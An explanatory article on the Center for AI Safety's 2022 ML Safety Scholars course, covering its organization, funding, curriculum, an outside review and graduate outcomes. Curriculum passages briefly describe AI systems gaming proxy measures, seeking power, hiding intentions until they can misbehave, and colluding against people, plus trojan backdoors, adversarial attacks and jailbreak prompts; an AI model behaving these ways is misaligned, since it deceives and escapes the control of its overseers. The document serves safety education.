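# ML Safety Scholars: the Center for AI Safety's 2022 summer course

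## What the program was and how it was organized

ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a paid, fully remote program for students who wanted to go into AI safety research, which aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, ran it once, in the summer of 2022. CAIS admitted just over a hundred students, most of them undergraduates, and 63 graduated. The ten-week program covered machine learning (building computer systems that learn from data), then deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), and finally the safety of such systems, in a new course by Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS.

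Nearly all the available information about how the program ran comes from its organizers. The fullest account is *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, a long report that the project manager, Thomas Woodside, wrote mainly for future organizers. He speaks for himself in it, not for CAIS. He makes many criticisms of the program, and these probably deserve more trust than his praise, since an organizer has some reason to be kind to his own program.

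### The organizers and their reasoning

CAIS was new when it ran the course; Cause IQ, a directory of American nonprofits, dates its formation to 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes the organization's work as technical research and field-building, meaning efforts to bring people into a research area and support them there. The $5.16 million grant announced there was made in November 2022, after the course had ended. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists several other projects from 2022, including a workshop and a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and paper prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference. Those projects were for people already doing research, while MLSS was for people who had yet to start.

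Woodside had a computer science degree from Yale and did research on machine-learning safety at UC Berkeley and CAIS, according to *Thomas Woodside*, a profile from CSET, the Georgetown University research center where he later held a fellowship. He designed the course materials and policies with Hendrycks and ran the program day to day himself, which took at least 30 hours a week. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk and similar causes, paid him for the first half of the project, and CAIS employed him for the second. The fund's *April 2023* (2023) lists a $50,000 grant to Woodside in January 2022 for research projects relevant to AI alignment. If that is the grant he means, it was made some months before anyone had the idea for the program.

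The organizers made their case for the course in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022), posted on May 4, 2022, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a discussion site for the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. The organizers argued that much safety research studies existing machine-learning systems, so nobody can contribute to it without knowing the fundamentals of machine learning. Many students learn these at university, but some have badly timed courses or a free summer. The organizers saw even less teaching on safety itself. They believed, without a survey of courses to support it, that no university devoted several weeks to the subject.

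MLSS used lectures that MIT, the University of Michigan and New York University had already put online, along with safety lectures that Hendrycks was going to release to the public whether or not the program ran. A determined student could have watched them all alone, for free, and could even have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for living expenses. Woodside accepts that MLSS therefore had to add something to self-study to be worth running.

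Woodside names several advantages the program was meant to have over studying alone. People who study alone let deadlines slip, so the program would set assignments and check them. They also get stuck, and looking for help online is slow and discouraging, so teaching assistants (TAs) would help them find answers faster. The program would also give them classmates. Many find applying for a grant intimidating, and funders who do little monitoring may hesitate over an applicant with no track record, whereas MLSS could look at students' work before paying them. Woodside also hoped that graduates could list the program on a résumé, where "self-studying" looks thin, though he was unsure how much the name would mean to employers. This last benefit was limited, since none of the TAs were professors and applicants who asked about reference letters were told they would not get one.

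### Eligibility, admissions and dates

The organizers wanted undergraduates interested in empirical safety research, which involves experiments on actual systems. Applicants had to be enrolled as undergraduates after the program ended, so high-school graduates about to start university were eligible. The exceptions were graduate students and recent graduates, who could apply but had lower priority than undergraduates.

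Students needed differential calculus, either linear algebra or introductory statistics, and programming experience, preferably in Python, which the course would use but not teach. They did not need to know any machine learning. Woodside later thought the programming requirement had been enforced too loosely, because some of the students he admitted clearly lacked the background. He recommends that future organizers ask applicants for evidence that they are comfortable writing a fairly large amount of code.

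Applicants to ML Safety Scholars gave their university, year and résumé on a form, and checked off any previous exposure to AI safety (three popular books, a reading group, ten or more papers) and to machine learning. The organizers wrote beside both lists that they did not expect any. Applicants also described their experience with online classes and any involvement with effective altruism. It is not known how much each answer counted, because Woodside kept the selection process private so that later applicants could not tailor their applications to it.

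The organizers announced the program only a few weeks after noticing the need for it. Applications closed on May 31, decisions went out by June 7 and teaching was to begin on June 20, so a student who read the announcement on its first day had 27 days to apply and less than seven weeks before the course began. One forum reader suggested an earlier announcement next time. Woodside agreed, though he saw some use in a late opening for students who had missed out on other summer positions because they lacked machine-learning knowledge. He gave the same advice in his retrospective, since many students had already made their summer plans by the time the application appeared.

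Even so, more than 450 people applied for just over 100 places, an admission rate of roughly 22 or 23 percent. The organizers had advertised on the EA Forum, on LessWrong (a related forum with a strong interest in AI risk), through EA Virtual Programs and in various EA groups. Woodside believes that word of mouth also spread the news, because some applicants did not seem to follow any of these regularly. Still, the EA movement had already reached most of the applicants. Four weeks of notice in these places will have favored students who were already following them.

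The organizers planned a nine-week program ending on August 19, with two weeks on machine learning, three on deep learning, three on ML safety and one on a final project. They meant each week to cover about as much as three weeks of the university courses the lectures came from, and estimated the workload at 30 to 40 hours a week, including assignments. The final project ended up taking two weeks, so the program ran for ten.

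### The stipend and its funding

Students who completed the program received $4,500, or $500 for each of the nine planned weeks. At 30 to 40 hours a week, that is between $12.50 and about $16.70 an hour. The day after the announcement, the organizers added an option for students with a conflict in the last week, who could skip the final project and receive $4,000. The first week's homework was a documentary that students had to rent, so the organizers raised every stipend by $4 to cover the rental.

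Woodside gives two reasons for the size of the stipend. It was comparable to what undergraduates often get in summer research grants and to what CHAI, an AI safety research center at UC Berkeley, had previously paid. He also wanted it to be fairly low, because a generous stipend might have drawn students who could already do research into an introductory course, and he thought they should usually be doing research instead. Later, 78 percent of graduates called the amount about right, but Woodside points out that they had known the amount and still chosen to come. He would consider a slightly higher stipend in future.

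The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the course through an experiment in decentralized giving. When it launched the scheme in February 2022, the Future Fund said that large funders often do not know about the best opportunities, so it would give discretionary budgets to independent, part-time grantmakers, whom it called regrantors. By April it had recruited more than a hundred. Regrantors recommended grants, and the fund's staff screened them mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually giving an answer within 72 hours. This speed probably helps explain how the course went from idea to public announcement in a few weeks.

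The Future Fund's June 2022 update listed the MLSS grant as up to $490,000 for up to 100 students. It was one of the larger regrants. CAIS's NeurIPS competition and ECCV prizes received $50,000 and $30,000 from the same scheme. If all 100 students had finished with a project, their stipends would have totaled $450,000, leaving $40,000 for the TAs and everything else. Only 63 graduated, so the actual total for stipends must have been considerably lower.

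### A student's week

Most of the week had no fixed hours. Students watched recorded lectures, worked on programming assignments, and did the readings, which they had to finish before that week's discussion section. The curriculum document included questions to prepare for each discussion. For the two weeks on machine learning, students who already knew the standard material could choose an advanced track from a PhD-level course, but they were warned that the TAs might be less able to help them.

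Students got help mainly through office hours, where they could bring questions to a TA. Each TA held two sessions a week, for 16 in all, which implies eight TAs at a time, or about one for every thirteen students at the start. (Woodside thanks nine by name; one TA fell ill, which may explain the difference.) Students could attend any session, and the organizers spread them across the day roughly in proportion to where students lived, with most in daytime for the Americas. Woodside found the TAs through his own contacts and the Slack workspace of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading-group course on AI safety. He looked for teaching experience as well as knowledge of the subject.

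Woodside recommends that anyone running a similar course hold office hours, and he recommends this more firmly than any other part of the format. Most students attended and found them useful, though some students had never heard the term "office hours" and did not know what the sessions were for. Some sessions were overfull and others nearly empty, depending on the day and hour, and struggling students could not always get through all their questions. Woodside would add one-on-one slots with TAs that students could book.

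Students could also post questions on Piazza, an online question-and-answer platform, where one TA each week was responsible for replying. Woodside thought Piazza was worth having but couldn't replace conversation, because complicated questions are hard to answer in writing.

The discussion sections were the weak point of the program. The organizers held three one-hour sections a week and required every student to attend at least one. They had too few TAs to lead small groups, so the TAs opened each meeting together, divided the students into video breakout rooms, and moved between them. Each room therefore had no leader for most of the hour. Some students reported that others in their room often did not participate, leaving them no one to talk to. Compulsory attendance must have made this worse, since it brought in students who had to be present but had no particular need to speak. Other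 students said they got a lot out of the sections. Woodside concluded that the sections needed facilitators and that he would not hold them again without one.

The written work was better received. Partway through the course, at Hendrycks's suggestion, students began reading published research papers, summarizing them and judging their merits. Students overwhelmingly liked this, and many mentioned it unprompted in their comments. The programming assignments were hard, and some had annoying bugs, but most students found them useful too. These opinions come from a survey of graduates, so they exclude students who left early and may have felt differently about the heavy workload.

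The assignment schedule also caused problems. Woodside had modeled it on university classes, so an assignment for week five, for example, was due on the Monday of week seven. University students who put off their homework still have to attend lectures, but this course's lectures were recorded, so a student with an extra week for the week-five assignment might not start week five's material until week six. Work then piled up on Mondays. Woodside extended deadlines for everyone several times and once canceled an assignment. He now recommends frequent, staggered deadlines immediately after the material they cover.

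Community was the hardest thing to provide remotely. The program had a fairly active Slack workspace and online coworking sessions. Some students used these heavily, and several groups of students who had not known each other ended up working together. The organizers held one social event, at the beginning, which was well attended. They did not hold another because Woodside prioritized other parts of the program. He says he does not really regret this, though he would give community more time if the program ran again.

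Seven guests, including Hendrycks, gave talks or answered questions over the summer. Among the others were the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger and Sam Bowman, as well as Joseph Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, whose essays on AI risk were on the reading list. Most events drew 15 to 20 students, a small share of those enrolled, but most students attended at least one and found them fairly helpful.

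## What the students were taught

MLSS began with basic machine learning, and by the fifth week students were reading research papers on AI safety. Only three of the eight weeks of lectures were about safety. The curriculum document lists the lectures, readings and assignments for each week.

| Weeks | Subject | Lectures | Main work to hand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Machine learning | MIT 6.036, or a PhD-level course from Carnegie Mellon | Exercises, labs and homework from the chosen course |
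| 3–5 | Deep learning | University of Michigan, with New York University on language and a Hugging Face tutorial | Programming assignments, lecture notes, write-ups of papers |
| 6–8 | ML safety | Hendrycks's Introduction to ML Safety | Written and programming assignments, write-ups of papers |
| 9–10 | Final project | None | The project |

The organizers advised most students to take the MIT track, even if they had studied machine learning before. It started with linear classifiers, which separate two kinds of data with a straight line (or a flat surface in higher dimensions). It then covered logistic regression and gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. The Carnegie Mellon track covered unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data, and kernel methods, which let linear techniques handle curved boundaries.

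The deep-learning weeks began with image classifiers. Week five covered recurrent networks, attention, language processing, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and three parts of a tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that distributes machine-learning models and software. The organizers made that week's programming assignment optional and asked for rough lecture notes instead. Students therefore learned about language models mainly through lectures, the tutorial and papers, and most of their required programming in these weeks involved images.

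### The readings

In the first week, students watched *We Need To Talk About A.I.*, a documentary for a popular audience in which the experts contradict each other. They had to pick a claim from it and investigate it. In week two they read about scale. The readings included Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, on the success of general methods that exploit more computing power, and a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on how language models improve with size. The organizers wanted students to get only the gist of the Kaplan paper.

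In week four, students read *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky's series of essays on how AI might transform the world. In week five, they read Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith focuses on capable systems that make plans and understand their situation. Power is useful for almost any goal, so such systems might seek it even if nobody wanted them to. For discussion, students had to analyze some common objections, such as the claim that deep learning cannot be deceptive because it is only matrix multiplication and nonlinear functions.

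Students had read two long arguments about the dangers of AI before their first safety lecture. The public version of the safety course does not start with such readings and leaves most of its discussion of existential risk until last. TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022) objected in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* that most existing material assumes readers are unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI. They did not want to assume this of machine-learning researchers. MLSS had less reason to avoid the assumption because most of its applicants came through the EA movement.

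The paper assignments began in week three, when students wrote summaries of at least 150 words on two standard techniques for training networks. From week four, they also had to describe a strength or weakness that the paper did not mention. They wrote about residual networks and then the transformer, the design behind modern language models, before moving on to safety papers. In week seven, for example, they read a critique of the idea of interpretability, a method for detecting unusual inputs, and a test of whether a popular visualization technique helps people understand image networks.

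All the discussion readings in the three safety weeks were by Woodside and Hendrycks. The questions asked for the strongest and weakest criticisms of each research area, but students chose these from a list in the reading. They could have tested the organizers' views better if at least one of these readings had been by someone who disagreed with them.

### The risk equation

The safety lectures used a formula from general risk analysis to organize the subject:

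Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which students read in week eight, defines a hazard as a source of danger, exposure as the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to the hazard, and vulnerability as their susceptibility to damage from it. Its formula for risk multiplies the three, but the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, so the formula is more useful for sorting safety measures than for calculating a risk.

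An engineer's review of the course, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, discusses the example of an injury on a wet floor. The wet floor is the hazard, walking across it is exposure, and brittle bones are a vulnerability. Mopping the floor removes the hazard. An alarm that prompts people to walk around the wet patch reduces exposure, and padding or anything else that makes a fall less damaging reduces vulnerability.

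Each of the course's four research areas can lower at least one factor in the formula. Robustness reduces vulnerability by helping AI systems withstand attacks and unusual events. Monitoring reduces exposure by identifying hazards. Alignment reduces the hazard in the model itself. In a talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks describes this as making a model inherently less bad, so that it stays safe if other controls fail. Systemic safety improves the conditions around the model, such as computer security and the quality of decisions about AI, and can lower all three factors.

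The reviewer objected to treating monitoring as a way to reduce exposure, arguing that exposure should mean contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring reveals hidden hazards. But the alarm in the wet-floor example does reduce contact, because people who hear it go another way. Woodside similarly says, in a reply printed in the review, that a detector could identify situations in which an AI system would be dangerous and stop its use there.

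Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the formula by dividing by the ability to cope with an accident. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would then have no upper limit. They also measure reliability in "nines". A system with success probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each additional nine cuts the probability of failure by a factor of ten. Most products have a level of reliability that is good enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this does not hold for an existential catastrophe, which is permanent and cannot be allowed to happen even once.

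The same part of the course covered several models of how accidents happen. In the Swiss cheese model, safety measures are imperfect layers, each of which may stop what another lets through. The bow tie model separates measures that prevent an accident from those that limit the damage. Both are based on a fairly simple chain of causes. Students also took notes on a talk by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson about STAMP, her framework for complex systems, in which safety is a property of the whole system, including its managers and rules. For the discussion, they explained an everyday problem, such as procrastinating on homework, first as a chain of events and then through wider contributing factors.

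### The four research areas

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out the four areas in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, one of the papers for week five. They define ML safety research as machine-learning research meant to make the technology's adoption more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. They want this work to start early, partly because a report for the US Department of Defense found that about 75 percent of the most critical decisions for a system's safety occur early in its development.

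Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his coauthors had kept existential risk implicit in the paper so that readers would not dismiss it. MLSS also assigned Woodside and Hendrycks's *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* as the discussion reading for weeks six to eight, which explicitly presents many of the same research areas as ways to reduce existential risk.

#### Robustness

The first robustness lecture was about adversaries, who alter an input to make a model fail. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake a cat for something else. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, a set of notes by the same engineer, describes the methods in the lecture. The attacker looks for the change that most increases the classifier's error, within a limit on how much the image can be altered. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, and projected gradient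 descent takes several smaller steps. In adversarial training, researchers train the model on images altered in this way. The lecture also covered certificates, mathematical guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within some distance of a given one.

The second lecture was about "black swans", rare events with extreme effects. In a more ordinary example, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should sometimes ignore a stop sign, such as one on someone's shirt. Students answered written questions on this material and programmed several adversarial robustness methods.

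#### Monitoring

Monitoring had five lectures, more than any of the other three areas. One covered calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. Another covered tools for looking inside models, with a warning that many of them produce attractive pictures that explain little. Another covered trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a face-recognition lock that works normally except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. The last lecture was on unexpected behavior, including proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on an imperfect measure of success without doing what its designers wanted.

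Besides the written questions, students had two programming assignments, on trojan detection and anomaly detection. An anomaly detector should give high scores to inputs unlike those the model learned from. One simple detector on the course's *Schedule* uses the classifier's confidence, for example by scoring each input as 1 minus the highest probability the classifier gives to any category.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal, and receives these five images (the numbers are invented):

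| Image | Highest probability | Anomaly score | True type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | Normal |
| Horse | 0.70 | 0.30 | Normal |
| Truck | 0.60 | 0.40 | Anomalous |
| Blurred dog | 0.40 | 0.60 | Normal |
| Chest X-ray | 0.20 | 0.80 | Anomalous |

The course's main metric for detectors, AUROC, is the share of normal–anomalous pairs in which the anomalous input gets the higher score. Three normal images and two anomalous ones make six pairs. The X-ray scores above all three animals, and the truck scores above the cat and the horse but below the blurred dog. The detector therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector would get 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

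AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of anomalies a detector catches against the share of normal examples it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. If each anomaly is paired with each normal example, the area under the curve equals the share of pairs in which the detector ranks the anomaly as more anomalous.

An operator using the detector has to choose a threshold. The threshold must be below 0.40 to catch both the truck and the X-ray, but then the blurred dog also sets off the alarm, so one normal image in three is falsely flagged. The course therefore also taught FPR95, the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95 percent of anomalies. In lecture slides on anomaly detection, Dietterich (2021) calls this kind of measure the most relevant to AI safety. A high false-alarm rate can be dangerous because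 operators may start ignoring the alarms.

#### Alignment

The alignment lectures distinguished honesty from truthfulness. A model is truthful if what it outputs is true, and honest if its output matches its own internal representation of what is true. A model could therefore be honest but wrong. The lectures also covered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones.

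Another lecture was on machine ethics, which aims to build models that recognize and act on moral considerations. It covered Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers had labeled morally important actions. An "artificial conscience" steered game-playing agents toward better behavior without lowering their scores. For the programming assignment, students used transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained on ethical judgments.

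For week seven, the curriculum also listed power aversion, meaning research on reducing the tendency of AI systems to seek power, but the lecture did not exist yet. When TW123 and colleagues announced the public course on August 6, in what should have been the seventh week of MLSS, they postponed the lecture until the fall because there was very little experimental research to draw on. Students had spent week five reading about power-seeking AI but had no lecture on research into reducing it. The announcement described the whole course as still in beta, with the MLSS students testing it. The online schedule from about early 2023 has slides for the power aversion lecture but no recording.

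#### Systemic safety

The lectures on systemic safety were about using machine learning to make the world better able to handle AI. They covered forecasting to improve decisions, defense against cyberattacks, and cooperation between AI systems. The announcement lists no assignment for this part, but students had to summarize and judge Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper that week. They also debated whether AI systems that cooperate well might collude against people.

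The course ended with lectures on existential risk and the balance between safety and capabilities. Hendrycks wanted researchers to avoid work that improves safety only by making AI more capable in general. In the final written assignment, students reviewed the course and assessed arguments about AI safety.

### An engineer's review

The engineer reviewed the course about a month after its public release, while taking part in Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers. The engineer knew industrial safety from the oil and gas business but had never worked in machine learning. The review is based on watching the lecture videos and browsing the review questions, so it gives little evidence about the programming assignments or the help that MLSS students got from TAs. It is useful because it comes from outside CAIS and goes through the course section by section. The engineer liked the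 use of established safety engineering and the emphasis on not advancing capabilities, but had many criticisms.

One criticism was that the four areas are fuzzy. The reviewer asked why a model whose goals carry over reliably from training to real use is not already aligned, and suggested that the goals may have been wrong in training too. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep robustness and alignment separate, though the lectures evidently did not make it clear. The reviewer also doubted that systemic safety was a barrier against accidents at all. Woodside replied that some of it is, such as preventing attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models. He defended the cyberdefense lecture similarly, arguing that a responsible developer's model could still contribute to a catastrophe if someone stole it and used it recklessly.

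The reviewer also noted that many of the methods were for image classifiers, and was not convinced that training on rotated images would help align a much more powerful system. Woodside agreed, but thought that such methods could give insight into what robustness requires in general. He did not give an example of a method that had carried over. The reviewer also did not see what trojans, which are planted by tampering with training data, had to do with an AI system that hides its intentions. Woodside explained that a trojan makes a model behave in a particular way in certain situations, which is perhaps similar to a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise, so methods for detecting one might help with the other.

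The reviewer also asked whether the course followed its own advice on capabilities, since making an image classifier robust looked much like making it better. Woodside said the two are anticorrelated, because robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. He conceded that anomaly detection is somewhat more closely tied to general capabilities. The reviewer also wondered why the course taught STAMP but never seemed to apply it, and the review includes no reply to that question.

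The reviewer's last major complaint was that the lectures on existential risk relied on surface-level arguments and the opinions of famous people, without describing step by step how current systems might lead to a catastrophe. Woodside replied that this part was incomplete and should be finished by the end of the fall. A commenter defended the light treatment, saying that some people want only the technical content and that a heavy emphasis on existential risk might put them off. The reviewer answered that it might then be better to drop the chapter. The problem was probably less serious for MLSS students, who had Carlsmith's report and the appendices to Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper, which describe possible failures in more detail.

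### How the subject has changed

The course's emphasis on image classifiers has dated the most. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) begins with the foundations of generative AI, which produces text and images, and gives only a refresher on deep learning. Most of the 2022 course's robustness examples were altered pictures, while researchers now often study prompts that get language models past their safeguards. Risk analysis has also moved toward general-purpose systems, the subject of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated the move to agents in 2021, when they suggested studying errors such as a digital assistant that can book a flight but picks the wrong destination.

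## What the records and the graduate survey show

Of the 104 students who enrolled in MLSS, 63 graduated and 41 left before the end, a completion rate of about 61 percent. In his November 2022 retrospective, Woodside bases some findings on the program's records, which cover all enrolled students, and others on a survey that covers only graduates.

### The graduates

The graduates came from about 40 universities, led by Georgia Tech with six students and UC Berkeley with five. About half (32) were in the United States. Britain had eight, Canada five and Australia three, and the rest were scattered across ten other countries. (The published country counts add up to 62, so one graduate is missing.)

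Half of the course's graduates were in their first or second year of university in the fall of 2022. First-years made up 18 percent, or about 11 people, most of whom had presumably just finished high school when the course began. Another 15 percent had completed their undergraduate studies. Of all the graduates, 78 percent were men, 19 percent were women, and 3 percent were nonbinary and other students.

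Many graduates already had some background in AI safety or machine learning:

| Experience before the program | Share of graduates |
|---|---|
| Some contact with EA or AI safety | 90% |
| Had read a book on AI safety | 66% |
| Had taken an online machine-learning course | 48% |
| Had taken a university course in machine learning or deep learning | 34% |
| Had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group | 29% |
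| Had done machine learning in a job | 26% |

Only about six graduates had never come across EA or AI safety before. Most of the others had already heard about the problem before taking MLSS, a technical course, and many had started learning the technical side too. Woodside did not publish the same figures for everyone he admitted, but he tested whether students who had taken an online machine-learning course or joined a safety reading group were less likely to drop out, and found no significant relationship.

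### The graduates' answers

Graduates had to complete the anonymous survey to receive their stipend, and they confirmed on a separate form with their names that they had done so. Woodside therefore got answers from every graduate but from none of the 41 students who left. Anonymity gave the graduates little reason to flatter the organizers, but students who disliked the course or found it too hard were more likely to have left before the survey. Woodside acknowledges this bias, which is common in this kind of evaluation. For example, *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, about a later training program called TARA, also reports a final survey, which all 19 people who completed the program filled in.

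Sixty-two percent of graduates rated the deep learning part of the course "very useful". They also rated the ML safety weeks highly, but found the two weeks on basic machine learning less useful. Most graduates had quite positive opinions of the program, according to Woodside, who published many of the other ratings only as charts.

Of the 63 graduates, 44 (70 percent) said that MLSS had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. The share of all students could be quite different. One cautious estimate in Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation of another program, assumes that the camp turned none of the people who skipped the survey into safety researchers. Under a similar assumption, that none of the students who left MLSS came to see AI safety as more important, the share falls to 44 out of 104, or 42 percent. If all of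 them did, it rises to 82 percent.

Even 42 percent would be a large share, but the survey asked graduates to judge at the end how their views had changed, with no measurement from before the course. The one-sided readings may also have influenced them. Woodside says he would now add counterarguments by Katja Grace, a researcher who has criticized the standard case for AI risk.

According to Woodside, many graduates were actively trying to work in AI safety, and the course had made them more confident in that choice. Others became less keen on safety research. He does not see this as necessarily bad, because many students had joined to find out whether the work suited them. He planned to survey them again in the spring to learn what they had gone on to do.

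Plans like these are weak evidence that the course changed anyone's career. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 forum post, quotes Jamie Bernardi, who ran a course at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety online. He says people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organizers never learn which later steps participants would have taken anyway. This problem is especially serious for MLSS because nearly all its graduates had encountered EA or AI safety before they applied.

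The answers about the stipend are more informative about what would have happened otherwise. Most graduates said they would not have done MLSS without it, and only five said money was their main motivation. Woodside considers those five a small drawback compared with the more than 30 motivated graduates who could not otherwise have taken part. His case for paying students is fairly convincing, though the graduates were answering a hypothetical question. A student who would have turned down an unpaid MLSS might still have learned the same material at university or in their spare time.

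Woodside also looked for patterns in the survey by gender, class year and region. First- and second-year undergraduates were more likely than others to say that the course had made them think they were a good fit for AI safety, and students in the United States were less likely to say so. Students in Asia were the least likely to report working more than 30 hours a week, and those in Europe the most likely. Because he tested nine survey answers against three characteristics, one or two of these patterns could easily have arisen by chance. The result for Asia is also based on at most seven graduates.

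He gives less detail about what students learned. He says most did well on a final exam and that their exam results and paper write-ups suggested "some grasp" of the safety material, but he does not give the scores. He found no significant link between graduates' grades and their earlier courses, gender or living in the United States. Preparation may still have mattered. All the graduates had passed nearly every assignment, some after a second attempt, so their grades may not have differed much.

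### Workload, deadlines and dropping out

Applicants had to confirm that they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many students later told Woodside that they had thought this was an exaggeration. In a future program, he would warn applicants that earlier students had made this mistake and that the course "really did take them 30-40 hours a week".

The survey only partly supports that warning. 47 percent of graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week on the course, but about one in five reported spending 20 hours or less. The work probably took much longer for students with weaker preparation, and some of them may have left before the survey.

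Students had the most trouble keeping up in the deep-learning weeks, which Woodside now thinks went too fast. With so much due on Mondays, students who fell behind carried unfinished work into the safety part of the course. He estimates that they spent about two weeks on ML safety instead of the planned three. The organizers seem to have tried to lighten the load. In the final curriculum, the week-five programming assignment is optional, part of the previous one is marked "now optional", and both research papers for the first safety week are optional.

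At first, students had to pass every assignment, usually with at least 70 percent. A student who failed one got extra time to improve it and nearly always passed on the second try, so poor work was easier to fix than missing work. Woodside eventually let students graduate with up to two assignments missing, because about six of them probably would not have finished in time otherwise, leaving about 57 graduates. He thinks he should have announced the rule at the start so that students could choose what to skip. The change did not help anyone who had already given up over one or two assignments.

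The official rules on extensions were also stricter than the practice. Before the course, TW123 and colleagues told an applicant with exams in the first week that short absences were fine but would not earn an extension. During the course, they officially gave extensions only for health problems and similar reasons, but students who asked without such a reason nearly always got one. This favored students willing to ask for something the rules did not allow. Woodside suspects that some of the others dropped out because they thought they could not get an extension, though he cannot say how many.

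He lists the reasons for leaving, and separately gives the share of all women and all men in the program to whom each reason applied:

| Reason for leaving | Students | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 | 20% | 9% |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 | 13% | 8% |
| Content harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 | 13% | 11% |
| Plagiarism | 8 | 17% | 5% |
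| Never submitted the first assignment or contacted staff | 4 | 3% | 4% |
| Work or school | 3 | 3% | 3% |
| Confusion after staff miscommunicated expectations | 2 | 3% | 1% |
| Unspecified | 6 | 7% | 5% |

The numbers add up to 56, not 41, because some students had more than one reason. Only eight gave difficulty or time as a reason, but the workload probably mattered to more. A student with a family problem or a job might have coped with a lighter course, and some of those who wanted to do other things might have managed both. When Woodside asked for feedback from the students who left, many wanted less work, and some suggested a lighter track for people with other commitments.

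He believes that a clearer warning about the hours required could prevent much of the dropout. The warning would probably raise the completion rate, partly by discouraging some people from enrolling. It could still have led to more graduates in 2022, because the organizers could have offered those places to some of the more than 300 applicants they turned away.

The 61 percent completion rate does not look unusually low compared with that of one later course. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67 percent of participants in a BlueDot course attended session 8 and 50 percent completed a project. The comparison is loose because MLSS was nearly full-time, paid its students, and let them graduate without a final project.

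### Plagiarism

Woodside suspected 19 students, about 18 percent of those who enrolled, of plagiarizing assignments. He lists plagiarism as a reason for only eight departures. He does not explain what happened to the other 11 students, so some may have graduated after redoing their work, left for other reasons or turned out to be innocent. He keeps his detection methods private so that future students can't evade them.

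At least two students seem to have enrolled intending to copy everything for the stipend, and the organizers expelled them without paying it. Most of the other cases probably resulted more from pressure. Students who struggled with the assignments plagiarized more, and Woodside says plagiarism usually happens when people submit work at the last minute. A student who was behind, believed no extension was available and stood to lose thousands of dollars had a strong motive to copy.

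Some students may not have understood the rules. Woodside had no detailed written policy at first, and one student did not seem to know what counted as plagiarism in a programming assignment. Woodside admits he had "naively assumed" that people involved in EA would not plagiarize. The program had also admitted a small group without an EA background, and he found no significant difference between them and the rest.

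For future courses he recommends a clear policy with examples, sterner warnings and more leniency on extensions. He accepts that the stipend probably increased plagiarism, but he would keep it because many good students needed it.

### Why more women left

Gender was the only significant predictor of dropping out that Woodside found. Women were more likely to leave, with an odds ratio of 5.5 and an 80 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 12.

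The odds of leaving are the number of people who leave divided by the number who stay. If one man in three leaves, the odds for men are 1 to 2, or 0.5. With an odds ratio of 5.5, the odds for women would be 2.75, so about 73 percent of women would leave. In this example, women are a little over twice as likely as men to leave, not 5.5 times as likely.

Researchers more often report 95 percent intervals, which are wider. The conversion uses natural logarithms, because the uncertainty in an odds ratio is roughly symmetrical on that scale. The logarithms of 2.6 and 12 are about 0.96 and 2.48, so the interval extends about 0.76 on either side of its middle. A 95 percent interval is wider by a factor of 1.96/1.28, or about 1.53, and so extends about 1.17 each way:

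95% interval ≈ e^(ln 5.5 ± 1.17) ≈ 1.7 to 18

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result still suggests a real gap, but the gap could be modest or enormous. The data are also less certain because the organizers did not have every student's self-reported gender, so staff judged it subjectively for this analysis.

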